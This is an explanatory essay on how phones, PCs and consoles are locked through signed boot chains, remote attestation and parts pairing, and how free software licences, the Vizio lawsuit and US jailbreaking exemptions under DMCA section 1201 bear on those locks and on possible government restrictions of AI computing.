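# Free software, right to repair and sideloading laws as counterweights to locked devices

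## How devices are locked and what a restriction on AI computing would need

Device lockdown is the use of technical and legal measures that let someone other than a device's owner decide what the device may run or which parts it accepts. Phones, tablets and games consoles usually come locked, while desktop and laptop PCs mostly do not. Nearly all of these machines are general-purpose computers, meaning that their processors could run any program, unlike a pocket calculator, which has one fixed task. The limits on a phone therefore come from its maker's choices rather than the hardware's capabilities.

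Several laws and legal practices limit device locks or help users avoid them. Free software licences let users run, study, change and share a program ("free" refers to freedom, not price). Exemptions in US copyright law allow some jailbreaking, which means removing a device's restrictions so that it runs software its maker has not approved. Right-to-repair laws require makers to supply parts, tools and manuals to owners and independent shops. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest platform companies to allow sideloading, which means installing apps from outside the official store. The drafters of these rules were mostly thinking about users, repairers and competition. The rules also matter for AI policy, because a government that wanted to stop people from developing AI on ordinary computers without permission would need locks like a phone's on machines that now have few. How much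 each rule would hinder such a government depends on which lock the rule affects.

### The chain of checks on a phone

The locks depend on digital signatures. A signer produces signatures with a private key, which is kept secret, and anyone can check them with the matching public key. Code signing means attaching a signature to software so that a device can check who approved it. A phone that carries Apple's public key can check that Apple signed a piece of software, but neither the phone nor its owner can produce Apple's signature.

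Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* describes how an iPhone checks its software from the moment it powers on. The processor first runs the Boot ROM, a small program in read-only memory that is built into the chip during fabrication and contains Apple's public key. The Boot ROM checks Apple's signature on the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system and can refuse one that lacks approval. Both programs are firmware, the low-level software that starts a device and controls its hardware. The bootloader then checks the kernel, the core of the operating system, before starting it. If the bootloader fails its check, the owner has to connect the phone to a computer and restore it to factory settings. The cellular radio and the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, check their own software in the same way.

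Once the kernel is running, it applies the same test to apps. All executable code must be signed with an Apple-issued certificate, according to Apple's *App code signing process in iOS, iPadOS, tvOS, visionOS, and watchOS*, and Apple verifies a developer's real-world identity before issuing one. Apple's *Intro to app security for iOS and iPadOS* explains that outside the EU, apps must also come from Apple's App Store and pass automated and human review there. Companies can distribute in-house apps to their own staff outside the store, but the phone still needs confirmation from Apple the first time someone opens such an app.

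An owner might still try to reinstall an old version of the system that Apple once signed. Apple's *Secure software updates* describes how the company prevents this. During an update, the phone sends Apple's server a cryptographic fingerprint of each component, the chip's unique number and a random value. If Apple still permits that version, the server signs these together, approving the version for that phone only. The random value stops anyone from saving the response and reusing it later. Once Apple stops signing an old version, an owner who kept a copy can no longer install it. Apple does this to keep people off versions with known security holes, but it could use the same mechanism to block a version for any other reason.

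The iPhone's owner holds no key anywhere in this chain. Android phones can be different. In the Android Open Source Project's *Device state*, the manufacturer holds the private key, but the bootloader can be locked or unlocked. While locked, it starts only an operating system with a valid signature. An owner who unlocks it can install a different operating system, but loses the data on the phone and sees a warning at each start. Google's Pixel phones also let owners load their own public key, which the phone uses to check what it starts. A phone can therefore use signature checks to detect tampering while letting its owner, and not only the manufacturer, decide which software to trust.

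Makers choose whether to offer these options and can withdraw them. Android Authority's *Samsung may be killing bootloader unlocking on all phones* (2025) described new Samsung software that seemed to remove the unlocking option worldwide. Previously, only US models had lacked it. The outlet found the option missing from its own non-US phone, though Samsung had not confirmed the change. The developers of GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android that runs on Pixels, expect Google to lock those phones too. Simons (2026), in *GrapheneOS claims Google is now waging war against it*, reported this prediction before Google had replied, and the developers are one side of a bitter dispute. Android's rules for apps remain looser than Apple's, but Bonggolto (2026), in *Android's sideloading freedom is about to get a lot more complicated worldwide*, reports that in 2027 anyone who sideloads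 an unverified app will face extra steps and a 24-hour wait.

### Remote attestation and parts pairing

Replacing a phone's operating system may stop a banking app from working even though the phone itself still works. The usual cause is remote attestation, in which a device proves cryptographically to a distant party what software it is running. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes the general scheme for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards. The device (the "attester") produces evidence about itself, and a "verifier" checks that evidence against a policy. A "relying party", such as a bank, uses the result to decide whether to deal with the device. The device builds up the evidence as it starts. Its read-only code measures the bootloader and signs or protects the record, then the bootloader measures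 the kernel, so that no layer can rewrite the record about itself.

On Android the best-known version is Google's Play Integrity service. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* describes the rules since May 2025. To earn the standard verdict, a phone with Android 13 or later must have a locked bootloader and a certified manufacturer's operating system. A phone with an unlocked bootloader can still earn a "basic" verdict, which shows little more than that it is a physical Android device. The proof depends on a key that Google places in the phone's hardware. As Google points out, the service itself blocks nobody, because each app's developer decides how to respond to a verdict. But if a developer insists on the standard verdict, an owner who has changed the operating system cannot use that developer's service on the phone without restoring the approved system.

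GrapheneOS's *Attestation compatibility guide* argues that developers have an alternative, because Android's underlying hardware attestation lets an app accept the signing keys of other operating systems. The project accuses apps that block it of enforcing Google's business interests rather than security. GrapheneOS has a stake in this, but its technical argument looks sound, and Google confirms that any Android developer can use the underlying attestation. Developers' motives are harder to establish, since some may simply have picked the service that takes less work.

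Parts pairing extends approval from software to components. The maker uses software to tie a component to one device, so that a replacement works fully only if the maker approves it. According to *About Mac parts and service history*, Apple calibrates each genuine part, stores the data on its servers at the time of manufacture, and retrieves it to finish a repair. For iPhones, Apple (2024) announced that it would restrict calibration for any part from a phone with Activation Lock or Lost Mode switched on, two features that protect lost and stolen phones. Anyone with the right tools can fit a part, but whether the calibration goes through depends on Apple's records. Some US states now restrict parts pairing.

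### PCs and consoles

A typical PC has a chain of checks too, called Secure Boot. PC makers load a set of trusted certificates into the firmware, including Microsoft's, and the firmware starts only a bootloader with a matching signature. Red Hat, which sells a version of the free operating system Linux, says its product starts with a very small bootloader, the "shim", which Microsoft signs after a public security review. The shim carries Red Hat's own certificates and uses them to check everything that loads after it. So on a PC with factory settings, even a rival to Windows depends on Microsoft's signature.

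The PC differs from other locked devices in that its owner can usually unlock it. Microsoft's *Secure Boot*, which dates from the Windows 8 era, lists the conditions for certifying a PC with an x86 processor (the family that Intel and AMD make). Users had to be able to add their own signatures and to turn Secure Boot off completely. Microsoft's *Disabling Secure Boot* gives the opposite condition for tablets with Windows RT, a sister edition from the same years, on which nobody was to be able to turn it off. Since Microsoft applied the same mechanism in opposite ways during the same period, the PC's openness seems to depend more on the terms of a certification programme than on anything inherent to PCs.

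Microsoft's 2011 certificate for signing Linux bootloaders expired in June 2026, which showed the value of being able to turn off Secure Boot. Debian, a volunteer Linux project, pointed out that existing machines should keep starting, because firmware is not expected to enforce expiry dates under the Secure Boot specification. But since the expiry, Microsoft can sign new versions of the shim only with a key it introduced in 2023, and a PC accepts them only if its firmware has the matching certificate. Red Hat knew of HP and Fujitsu hardware that could not be updated with that certificate. If someone finds a serious flaw in the old shim, the owners of such machines will have to keep the flawed version unless they turn off Secure Boot, which they could not do on a machine that lacked the option.

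The PC is even less restricted after start-up, when its operating system will normally run any program, including one the owner wrote. Apple's Mac computers fall between the PC and the iPhone. By default, Mac apps from outside Apple's store need a certificate from Apple and a separate approval called notarization, according to Apple's *App code signing process in macOS*. A games console such as the Nintendo Switch is locked down much like the iPhone. It runs games its maker has licensed, and the owner has no approved way to install another operating system.

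### Technical, legal and contractual locks

The locks described so far are all technical. They block an action whether or not the owner has a right to take it. Technical locks can break. A flaw in an iPhone's Boot ROM, for example, would last as long as the chip, since nobody can rewrite read-only memory.

US copyright law adds a separate barrier. With some exemptions, it forbids circumvention, which means getting past a digital lock (any technical measure that controls access to software or content) without the copyright owner's authority. A person who defeats the lock can therefore still face a lawsuit. An exemption makes the attempt lawful but does not require the maker to hand over a key.

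Contracts can add further restrictions. Nintendo's licence agreement for the Switch says that the console's software is "licensed, not sold". It forbids owners to reverse engineer the software or bypass the console's protections "unless otherwise permitted by law", so a new legal right for owners can override that ban without Nintendo's consent. The agreement also requires anyone whose licence has ended to stop using the console, and warns that an update may leave a modified console permanently unusable. BGR's *Yes, Nintendo Can Brick Your Switch 2* reports that the terms for the newer Switch 2 go further, allowing Nintendo itself to make the console unusable if the owner breaks the rules.

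Makers give several reasons for locking devices, most often malware. Microsoft describes bootkits, malicious programs that start before Windows and are then almost impossible to detect, and Apple argues that developers who must identify themselves are less likely to write malicious apps. The next most common reason is theft. Apple attributes Activation Lock to requests from customers and law enforcement officials, and the limits on parts are meant to make stolen phones less valuable for scrap. Apple's *Longevity, by Design* (2024) defends parts pairing and includes safety among the company's principles for repair, particularly with third-party batteries. For consoles, the main reason is copyright. Fortune (2025) presented Nintendo's tougher terms as a step against pirated games. Technical documents give less space to revenue, but Apple and the console makers openly take a share of sales in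 their own stores and defend it as payment for the platforms they built.

### What a restriction on AI computing would need

To prevent unauthorized AI development on ordinary computers, a government would need hardware that refuses some workloads or reports them. Existing code signing would not be enough, because a signature shows who approved a program, not what the program is computing. An approved programming tool can train a model, and the model itself is data, which code signing does not cover. Some proposals for AI chips would build such controls into the hardware. The government would also need locked firmware, since an owner who can replace the firmware can remove the limit or falsify the report. PC owners could therefore no longer be allowed to turn the lock off. Someone would have to issue permissions, hold the keys and withdraw approval when a project broke the rules. The government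 would also need penalties for tampering, because people do break locks. Remote attestation could extend the restriction further, as cloud services and model suppliers could turn away any machine that failed to prove it was locked. Birkholz and colleagues already list a similar use, in which a manufacturer releases an AI model, or the key to decrypt it, only to devices that pass the check, partly to hide the model from its own customers.

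Whoever issued those permissions would decide who may build AI. They could use the same key to stop a dangerous project, a competitor or a critic of the government, and the block would take effect inside the machine before any court had reviewed it. Phone makers already have a smaller version of this power over apps. The Pixel's compromise is to let the owner set a key, which preserves protection against malware because the owner wants that protection. This would not work for a restriction on AI development, which is aimed at the owner and therefore requires somebody else to hold the key.

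The laws and disputes over device lockdown bear on different layers of the machine:

| Layer | Who usually decides now | Case that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | The maker, though most PC owners can switch the check off | Free software licences; safety rules for routers and 3D printers |
| Operating system | The maker on phones and consoles, the owner on most PCs | Jailbreaking exemptions; safety rules for operating systems |
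| Apps | Apple on iPhones outside the EU, the owner on most PCs | Digital Markets Act; Android's developer registration |
| Parts | The maker, through its calibration records | Right-to-repair laws |
| Interfaces (the functions and data open to other companies' products) | The platform company | Interoperability duties in the Digital Markets Act |
| Chips | The chip maker | Controls on AI chips; right-to-compute laws, which limit government restrictions on computing |

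## Free software licences and locked hardware

Programmers, not legislators, wrote the oldest of these rules. Richard Stallman, an American programmer, launched the GNU Project in 1983 to build an operating system that its users could change, and two years later he founded the Free Software Foundation (FSF) to support it. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* lists four freedoms that users must have: to run a program for any purpose (freedom 0), to study and change it (freedom 1), to pass on copies (freedom 2) and to pass on changed versions (freedom 3). Freedoms 1 and 3 depend on access to the source code, the form of a program that programmers write and edit. Companies often ship only object code, which a processor can run but people can hardly read.

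A developer could grant these freedoms by giving up copyright altogether, but then a company could improve the program and sell the result without its source code. Copyleft is a licence condition that prevents this by requiring anyone who distributes the software to pass on the same freedoms. The condition is enforceable because copyright law bars people from copying or changing a program without the owner's permission. The developer keeps the copyright and gives everyone permission on those terms. A company that ships the program but withholds the source code loses its permission, and the copyright owner can sue it for infringement. The best-known copyleft licence is the GNU General Public License (GPL), whose version 2 dates from 1991. It covers the Linux kernel, which runs on Android phones, most web servers, and many televisions and routers.

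### TiVo and version 3 of the licence

TiVo's digital video recorder, on sale from 1999, ran Linux. The company published the source code of its modified version, as the GPL required. But the recorder checked a digital signature to stop owners from modifying the software, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *FSF Publishes New Quick Guide on GPLv3*. TiVo could change the software on recorders it had already sold, but their owners could not. The FSF named this practice "tivoization". The GNU Project holds that such a lock makes freedom 1 "an empty pretense", and that the locked copy is not free software even if its source code is.

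People who followed the case disagree about how locked the recorder was. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, thought the complaint overblown. In *Dual-Licensing Linux Kernel with GPL V2 and GPL V3* (2007), he wrote that an owner could take out the hard disk, install another version of Linux on it and put it back. The Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC), a New York non-profit that enforces copyleft licences, also departs from the FSF's account. Its *Judge in Vizio Case Rules on Issue Irrelevant to Rights Under Copyleft* (2025) cites TiVo as a case where owners could install new firmware but would lose the company's own TV application. If that is right, TiVo stopped owners from keeping a working video recorder after changing the software, which is a narrower restriction than refusing all changed software.

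The FSF responded with version 3 of the GPL, published in June 2007 after four drafts. CERN's *O2 License Information* reproduces the text. Its rule on locked hardware, in section 6, applies to a "User Product", meaning anything people normally use for personal, family or household purposes, or anything sold for building into a home. Doubtful cases count as User Products. So does a product with many business customers, unless business is its only significant use. A laptop therefore qualifies, but a server built only for data centres presumably does not.

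Anyone who sells or leases a User Product containing GPLv3 software must supply "Installation Information" with the source code. This covers any methods, procedures, keys or other information the owner needs to install and run a changed version on that product. It must be enough to ensure that the changed program never stops working merely because it was changed. The GNU Project's *A Quick Guide to GPLv3* adds that makers may still use cryptographic keys for any purpose, and must disclose a key only if the owner needs it to change the GPL software. On that reading, a maker could keep its own key secret and comply by letting owners load theirs, as Google does on Pixel phones, or by letting them turn off the signature check, as on most PCs.

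A maker does not have to supply Installation Information if nobody, including the maker, can install changed software, as with a program in read-only memory. Few makers of internet-connected devices would want to use this exception, because they could then never fix a security flaw. The maker also does not have to provide support, warranty or updates for software that the owner has changed. Network operators may refuse a changed device only if the change itself seriously harms the network or breaks its communication rules.

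Section 3 of the licence deals with the anti-circumvention laws that many countries passed to carry out a 1996 copyright treaty. It states that no program under version 3 counts as part of an "effective technological measure", the kind of lock those laws protect. Distributors also waive any legal power to forbid circumvention done by exercising rights under the licence. A company may still build a digital lock out of version 3 code, but it cannot use these laws against people who break that lock by changing the code.

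The waiver looks stronger than the declaration, since a company can give up its own rights but may not be able to decide what a statute covers. The Free Software Foundation Europe's *How GPLv3 addresses the EUCD and DMCA* discusses an earlier draft and reports that sceptics compared the clause to declaring that a cannabis leaf is not cannabis. It replies that biology determines what a leaf is, but not the status of a software mechanism. A court might accept that argument. The waiver, however, binds only those who distribute the code, so a film studio whose films the lock protects has presumably waived nothing.

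### Why Linux stayed on version 2

These clauses protect only programs whose developers adopt them, and the developers of Linux refused. Torvalds (2006) called it "insane" to require people to hand over their private signing keys and said he did not want to convert any of his code to version 3. That September, ten kernel maintainers published a longer attack on the second draft, *The Dangers and Problems with GPLv3* (Bottomley, Carvalho Chehab and colleagues, 2006). They found media companies' attempts to control people's devices "deeply disturbing", but argued that Linux had succeeded because version 2 left everyone free to use the software for any purpose, which let companies with conflicting aims work on it together. They regarded a ban on locking as a restriction on use. They also thought that the FSF's redrafts kept covering harmless uses of encryption, and that deciding which locks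 are abusive was a political judgement the FSF had no right to impose on other people's contributions. Finally, they feared that the patent terms would drive companies away and that incompatible licences would split the free software world.

Torvalds did not sign. He explained in *An Ode to GPLv2* (2006) that he had meant to write about why version 2 was so good instead of why he disliked version 3. He gave people source code and wanted their improvements back, but he thought the design of their hardware was their own business.

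Stallman put the opposing case in the GNU Project's *Why Upgrade to GPLv3*. Version 3 lets makers add digital locks or any other feature, he argued, but ensures that owners are equally free to remove them. He argued against relying on competition to keep bad features in check, saying that "a choice of masters isn't freedom" and that competition cannot help where the law forbids the alternative, as with DVD players that ignore the industry's restrictions. He conceded that nobody may combine code under versions 2 and 3 in one program, but pointed out that separate programs can run side by side in one operating system.

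Stallman was mostly right on that last point, because Linux distributions have shipped software under both versions ever since. The FSF also met part of the maintainers' complaint about drafting by limiting the rule on keys to User Products in the final text. The central dispute is harder to settle. "Restriction on use" is an odd description from the owner's side, because version 3 puts no limit on what an owner does with the software. But it does limit what a manufacturer can build around the software, and the maintainers counted manufacturers among the people whose freedom had made Linux succeed.

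A change of mind would not have been enough to move the Linux kernel to GPLv3. Szmidt (2006), in *Kernel developers' position on GPLv3*, pointed out that the move would need written permission from everyone who had contributed a legally significant amount of code. Linux had thousands of contributors by then.

Android phone manufacturers therefore have to publish the source code of their kernels but, on the usual reading of GPL version 2, may lock the bootloader and keep the key. On that reading, Samsung's apparent removal of the unlocking option would not breach the licence. Most of the rest of Android is under licences without copyleft. If Linux had moved to version 3, phone makers would have had to let owners install their own kernels or switch to another kernel, and some might well have switched. Apple shipped an old version of Bash, a command-line program, for years after newer versions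 moved to GPL version 3, and in 2019 it replaced Bash as the default on Macs with a program without copyleft.

### Software Freedom Conservancy v. Vizio

The source code that a distributor owes under version 2 includes "the scripts used to control compilation and installation" of the program. Torvalds denied that this could cover private keys. SFC thinks that it entitles owners at least to the scripts the maker used to install the software, and that owners should be able to put their own changes on the device. A lawsuit in California has tested part of this disagreement and the question of who may enforce the licence.

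SFC bought a Vizio television in 2018. The set ran Linux, and SFC asked for the source code. According to heise online's *TV Software*, Vizio sent code several times, but it was always incomplete or could not be compiled. PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial that could shake the smart TV ad* reports six failed submissions. SFC sued Vizio in October 2021. Walmart has owned Vizio since 2024.

The suit is unusual because SFC did not write the software and is suing as a customer. SFC mainly argues that the GPL is a contract between Vizio and the developers of Linux, and that buyers are "third-party beneficiaries", people outside a contract who can enforce it because the parties meant it to benefit them. Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* (2026) describes a second argument. A menu on the television allegedly offered the source code to anyone who asked, and SFC says one of its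 employees accepted the offer through customer support, which would have created a contract directly with Vizio. SFC wants the court to order Vizio to hand over the code, a remedy that contract law allows. In *The story of the Vizio lawsuit*, a talk about the case, the speaker stresses that SFC is not asking for money.

The court first had to decide whether a contract claim could go ahead, since federal copyright law displaces state-law claims that merely duplicate it. In December 2023 it held that copyright law did not displace SFC's claim and refused to end the case in Vizio's favour. The German news site heise online understood the court to have accepted buyers as beneficiaries. DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024) read the order as only allowing that question to proceed. Later events support this more cautious reading.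 In February 2026 the judge found that both of SFC's arguments depended on disputed facts and left them to a jury.

On 23 December 2025, Vizio won a ruling about locked devices. According to Open for Business, the judge found nothing in the licences that required Vizio to allow reinstallation of modified code "while ensuring the devices remain operable after the source code is modified". Baker Botts, a law firm that advises companies, concludes that makers need not let owners reinstall modified software at all. SFC replies that Vizio had asked the court to reject a claim nobody was making. SFC says it never argued that Vizio's own TV application must keep working after an owner changes the system, just as a laptop buyer who installs Linux doesn't expect Microsoft Word to keep working.

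The quoted sentence treats reinstalling software and keeping the device working as a single issue, so it leaves unclear whether an owner may install a changed system that lacks Vizio's features. The decision gives manufacturers a useful precedent to cite, but it comes from a Californian trial court and does not bind other courts.

The trial in Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC) v. Vizio has been postponed repeatedly. Kühn (2026), in *Some Unfortunate Delays in our Struggle for Copyleft Justice*, recounts that the court removed a January 2026 trial from its calendar about an hour before a preliminary hearing. FOSS Force's *Docket Traffic Jam Delays Software Freedom Conservancy vs Vizio Trial* (2026) relayed his explanation that another trial was taking longer than the court had expected. In June, Torque News' *TV open source trial could shape whether car owners can demand dashboard* reported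 that SFC had listed a trial for 10 to 19 August. By September, SFC's case page gave the date only as "late 2026". A win for SFC could let millions of device owners demand source code without waiting for a programmer to sue, though they would still need a way past any signature check on the device.

### The dispute over Secure Boot

In 2011, Microsoft announced that PCs certified for Windows 8 would have to ship with Secure Boot, which checks the signatures of startup software, switched on. That September, Matthew Garrett, then a developer at Red Hat, warned that a PC carrying only Microsoft's and the manufacturer's keys would refuse to start an ordinary copy of Linux. Microsoft answered that manufacturers could decide whether to let customers turn the check off, but Garrett's concern was that nothing obliged them to. The FSF started a petition asking manufacturers to leave owners in control,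 and called the alternative "restricted boot".

Microsoft's certification rules of December 2011 required an off switch on x86 PCs, as the critics wanted, but forbade one on devices with ARM processors, such as Windows RT tablets. Microsoft did not attribute the difference to any technical feature of the processors. A plausible explanation is its position in the two markets. It dominated the PC market, where a permanent lock would have annoyed business customers who still installed older versions of Windows and invited antitrust trouble by shutting out rivals. In tablets it was a newcomer competing with Apple's locked iPad.

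Although owners could turn Secure Boot off, distributors did not want to tell beginners to change firmware settings before they could try Linux. Fedora, a distribution that Red Hat sponsors, considered asking every PC maker to install a Fedora key, but smaller distributions could not have done the same. A key shared by all Linux distributions would have needed an organisation to guard and pay for it. Fedora instead paid $99 to use Microsoft's signing service and had Microsoft sign a shim like the one in Red Hat's own product. SUSE, another distributor, added a way for owners to approve their own keys by confirming the choice at the keyboard during start-up.

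In 2012 Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu distribution, planned to replace GRUB 2, a bootloader licensed under version 3 of the GPL. Canonical thought the licence's Installation Information clause might force it to reveal its private signing key if a manufacturer sold an Ubuntu PC on which Secure Boot could not be turned off. The FSF told Canonical that it ran no such risk, and Canonical went back to GRUB 2, but the clause had nearly led it to drop version 3 software without unlocking any PCs.

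Garrett's fear did not come true on x86, where Linux still installs on most PCs. The protection is weak, however, because Microsoft's 2015 rules for Windows 10 let manufacturers decide whether desktop and laptop PCs include a switch to turn off Secure Boot. Most have kept the switch, but no copyleft licence requires them to, since the firmware that contains it is usually proprietary.

### The political argument

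Stallman warned about locked computers long before Secure Boot. His short story "The Right to Read" (1997) imagines a student, Dan Halbert, who could go to prison for lending a classmate his computer, because she might read his books. Only licensed professionals may legally use debuggers, which are tools for inspecting a running program. Free operating systems exist but are illegal, and people could not install one anyway without their computer's master password, which the authorities and Microsoft withhold. The story is about copyright, but enforcement depends on controlling the whole computer, because anyone with a debugger could get around a limit on books.

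In "Can You Trust Your Computer?" (2002), Stallman discussed industry plans for "trusted computing", which would put keys into a computer and keep them secret from its owner. He called it "treacherous computing" and asked who should control a computer. Programs could download new rules and apply them automatically, he argued, so Microsoft or the US government could stop every computer from opening a document it disliked. The essay was too pessimistic about PCs, and Stallman himself said in a later note that the first generation of security chips had failed at remote attestation for digital locks. It fits phones better, where some owners who change their operating system already lose access to apps because of verdicts from Google's Play Integrity service.

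Cory Doctorow, a Canadian-British novelist and activist, widened the argument beyond copyright in "The Coming War on General Computation", a talk in Berlin in December 2011. He argued that lawmakers can usually regulate a special-purpose tool by removing a feature. Banning hands-free phones in cars, for example, leaves the cars usable. But nobody knows how to make a general-purpose computer that runs every program except one. The nearest substitute, he said, is a computer with hidden software that monitors its owner and overrides the owner's instructions. His example was Sony, which in 2005 sold music CDs that secretly installed software to prevent copying. The software hid itself from the computer's owner, and malware writers then used it to hide their own programs.

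Doctorow predicted that the copyright fight would be minor compared with later ones. Once computers controlled cars, radios, 3D printers and laboratory equipment, regulators with more serious worries than the music industry's would ask for machines that blocked certain programs. He did not dismiss those worries, and expected that some future programs would frighten him too. But he argued that such restrictions would fail to stop determined people and would leave everyone else with computers that someone else controlled.

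The prediction about motives has held up well, and AI is an obvious further example. The claim that locks must fail is less certain. It is strongest for a program that one person can run on any laptop, because a single unlocked machine is enough. Regulators have far fewer machines to watch when a task needs thousands of specialised chips. Stallman's principle does not depend on whether locks work, because he objects to anyone but the owner controlling the device. Critics can reply that many people knowingly buy locked phones for protection against malware. That justifies offering a lock, but not preventing the owner from removing it.

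### Code that copyleft does not reach

A licence binds only people who need its permission to copy, change or distribute the licensed code. A company can keep a lot outside the licence, as Nvidia does with the processors that do much of the world's AI training. In 2022 Nvidia published the source code of its Linux kernel drivers under both GPL version 2 and a licence without copyleft, and in 2024 it announced that its newest data-centre chips would work only with these open drivers. Owners can study and change the drivers, but firmware on a small separate processor inside the chip does much of the work of managing it. Nvidia released that firmware only as signed object code, and the chip rejects altered versions.

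Moving to version 3 would not open the firmware, which is a separate program under Nvidia's own terms. Nvidia holds the copyright, so it needs nobody's permission to keep the firmware closed. The firmware could therefore limit what the chip computes even if the whole driver remained free software.

Version 3 of the GPL does not bind cloud companies that only run the software on their own servers. It lets anyone run and change a program privately without conditions, and letting customers use the program over a network does not count as distributing it. A related licence, the GNU Affero GPL, requires operators of modified network services to offer their source code, but it gives customers no control over the servers. Version 3 also does not bind a bank that rejects phones with a changed operating system, unless the bank supplied the phone.

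A government could order manufacturers to lock their computers without breaching anyone's licence. The GNU Project accepts, for example, that developers cannot override export controls, and requires only that a free licence not make compliance with them a condition of using the program. Under version 3 of the GNU General Public License, a manufacturer that cannot satisfy both the licence and the law may not distribute the software at all. Locked consumer PCs would therefore probably ship without version 3 software, but they could still include Linux, which is licensed under version 2. A licence that forbade dangerous AI work would also no longer be a free software licence, because it would violate freedom 0, the freedom to run a program for any purpose.

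Some free software groups now ask legislators for rights that licences cannot give them. The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE) demands "device neutrality", a right to install any software on any device, in a notice on its page *GPLv3*. Others have petitioned for exemptions from the US ban on circumventing digital locks, and F-Droid, a catalogue of free Android apps, is fighting Google's plan to register app developers.

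## Jailbreaking and the US ban on breaking digital locks

An owner whose device blocks modified software can try to break the lock. In the United States, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) may make this illegal even if the owner pirates nothing. Congress passed the Act in 1998, when film and music companies feared that perfect copies of their works would spread over the internet. The companies planned to protect their works with encryption and passwords, and Congress made it illegal to break those protections. But copyright also covers software, and nearly every modern device contains some, so the law now applies to phones, tractors and hospital scanners as well as films.

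### What section 1201 forbids

The main ban is on circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, whether by decrypting, bypassing, removing or disabling it. A lock that is easy to break still counts as effective if, in normal operation, it requires something the copyright owner has authorised, such as a key or password, to reach the work. The company that wrote a phone's software usually owns the copyright in it, so owning the phone does not give anyone the authority to break its lock.

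Two further bans cover the supply of tools. The first prohibits making, importing, selling or otherwise providing a product or service for getting past access controls if it was primarily designed for that purpose, has little other commercial use, or is marketed for it. The second places the same restrictions on tools that defeat copy protections. Congress did not ban the act of defeating a copy protection, since ordinary copyright law already decides whether the copying is legal.

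Courts disagree about whether the main ban in section 1201 applies only to circumvention connected to copyright infringement. In 2004 the Federal Circuit, a US appeals court, held that it does, and ruled against Chamberlain, a maker of garage door openers that had sued a rival over a compatible remote control. But in 2010 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that the statute requires no such connection, so an owner there cannot safely assume that a lawful purpose makes breaking a lock legal.

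Some permanent exceptions cover law enforcement, encryption research, security testing, the protection of personal data and of children, and non-profit libraries and schools that want to examine a work before buying it. The exception closest to jailbreaking is for reverse engineering. A person who lawfully has a copy of a program may break a lock solely to learn how to make an independently created program work with it, and may make and share tools for that purpose. But the exception applies only to information that was not already readily available, and only if the work does not infringe copyright. In 2000 a New York court refused to apply it to a hacker magazine that had posted DeCSS, a program for decrypting DVDs, although supporters said people needed DeCSS to play films on Linux. It is uncertain whether the exception protects someone who only wants to run an unapproved app, which is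 one reason people have sought separate permission to jailbreak.

A copyright owner can sue for its actual losses or for between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention or each tool supplied. A court can triple the award if the defendant broke the law again within three years. Someone who jailbreaks a phone out of curiosity risks a lawsuit but not prison, because criminal penalties apply only to people who act wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. Those people, who can include sellers of jailbreaking tools, face up to five years in prison and a $500,000 fine for a first offence, and double those maximums for later ones.

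### The three-yearly exemptions

Congress expected that the ban might sometimes prevent lawful uses of works, so it added what legislators called a "fail-safe". Every three years the Librarian of Congress, who heads the national library, can exempt classes of works from the ban. The Librarian acts on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, the head of the US Copyright Office. The Register must first consult the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department.

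The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026) sets out the steps for the current rulemaking, the tenth. The Office first invites petitions, then groups the requests for new exemptions into classes and opens three rounds of written comments. Supporters must present their whole case, with evidence, in the first round. Opponents answer in the second, and supporters may reply in the third but not raise anything new. The Office then holds online hearings on points that remain unclear, and it may send participants written questions. After consulting NTIA, the Register recommends exemptions with proposed wording, and the Librarian issues the final rule. The process takes about sixteen months.

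Supporters of an exemption have to show that the ban harms people's ability to make "noninfringing uses" of a class of works, or is likely to do so in the next three years. Copyright law permits these uses, often as fair use. Whether a use is fair depends mainly on its purpose, the kind of work, how much of the work someone uses, and the effect on the work's market. The Register requires a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning that the harm must be more likely than not.

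The statute also lists five factors for the Librarian to weigh (final rule, Federal Register, 2024). They are the availability of copyrighted works in general; their availability for non-profit archives, preservation and education; the ban's effect on criticism, news reporting, teaching and research; circumvention's effect on the works' market or value; and anything else the Librarian considers appropriate.

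The open-ended last factor allows the Librarian to consider concerns that have little to do with copyright. In 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency opposed an exemption for vehicle software because owners might use it to disable emission controls. The Librarian granted the exemption but delayed it for a year to give other agencies time to respond. NTIA (2015) had advised against making the procedure a forum for such questions, which it thought the responsible agencies should handle.

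Before 2018, supporters had to prove their case again in every round. They can now renew an existing exemption with a paragraph or two and a sworn declaration that people still need it. The Office recommends renewal unless it receives "meaningful opposition", which means evidence, rather than speculation, that the earlier record is no longer reliable. Such evidence could be a new court ruling, technology or business model.

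In 2024 the Register of Copyrights recommended renewing every exemption for which someone had filed a petition. One exemption, which had let people with physical disabilities break locks on video games to use alternative controllers, lapsed because nobody petitioned to renew it.

### From phones to routers

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, requested the first jailbreaking exemption, which the Librarian granted in July 2010. Apple had opposed it, arguing that a jailbroken iPhone infringed the copyright in its operating system and was more likely to crash or catch malware. The Register found that a typical jailbreak changed fewer than 50 of the more than 8 million bytes in the program. She thought that changing the system to run an independent developer's app was probably fair use, and that Apple was mainly defending its control over apps, which copyright does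 not protect.

The 2010 exemption covered only phones. In 2012 the Librarian renewed it but refused to add tablets, because the Register considered the category too vague and thought it might include e-book readers, handheld game consoles and laptops. The Librarian also refused to add game consoles, after their makers argued that people mostly jailbroke them to play pirated games.

In 2010 Sony removed a feature for installing Linux from the PlayStation 3. In January 2011 George Hotz, a programmer known for jailbreaking iPhones, published a key that let people run unapproved software on the console. Sony sued him under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, among other laws, and he settled by agreeing not to tamper with its products again.

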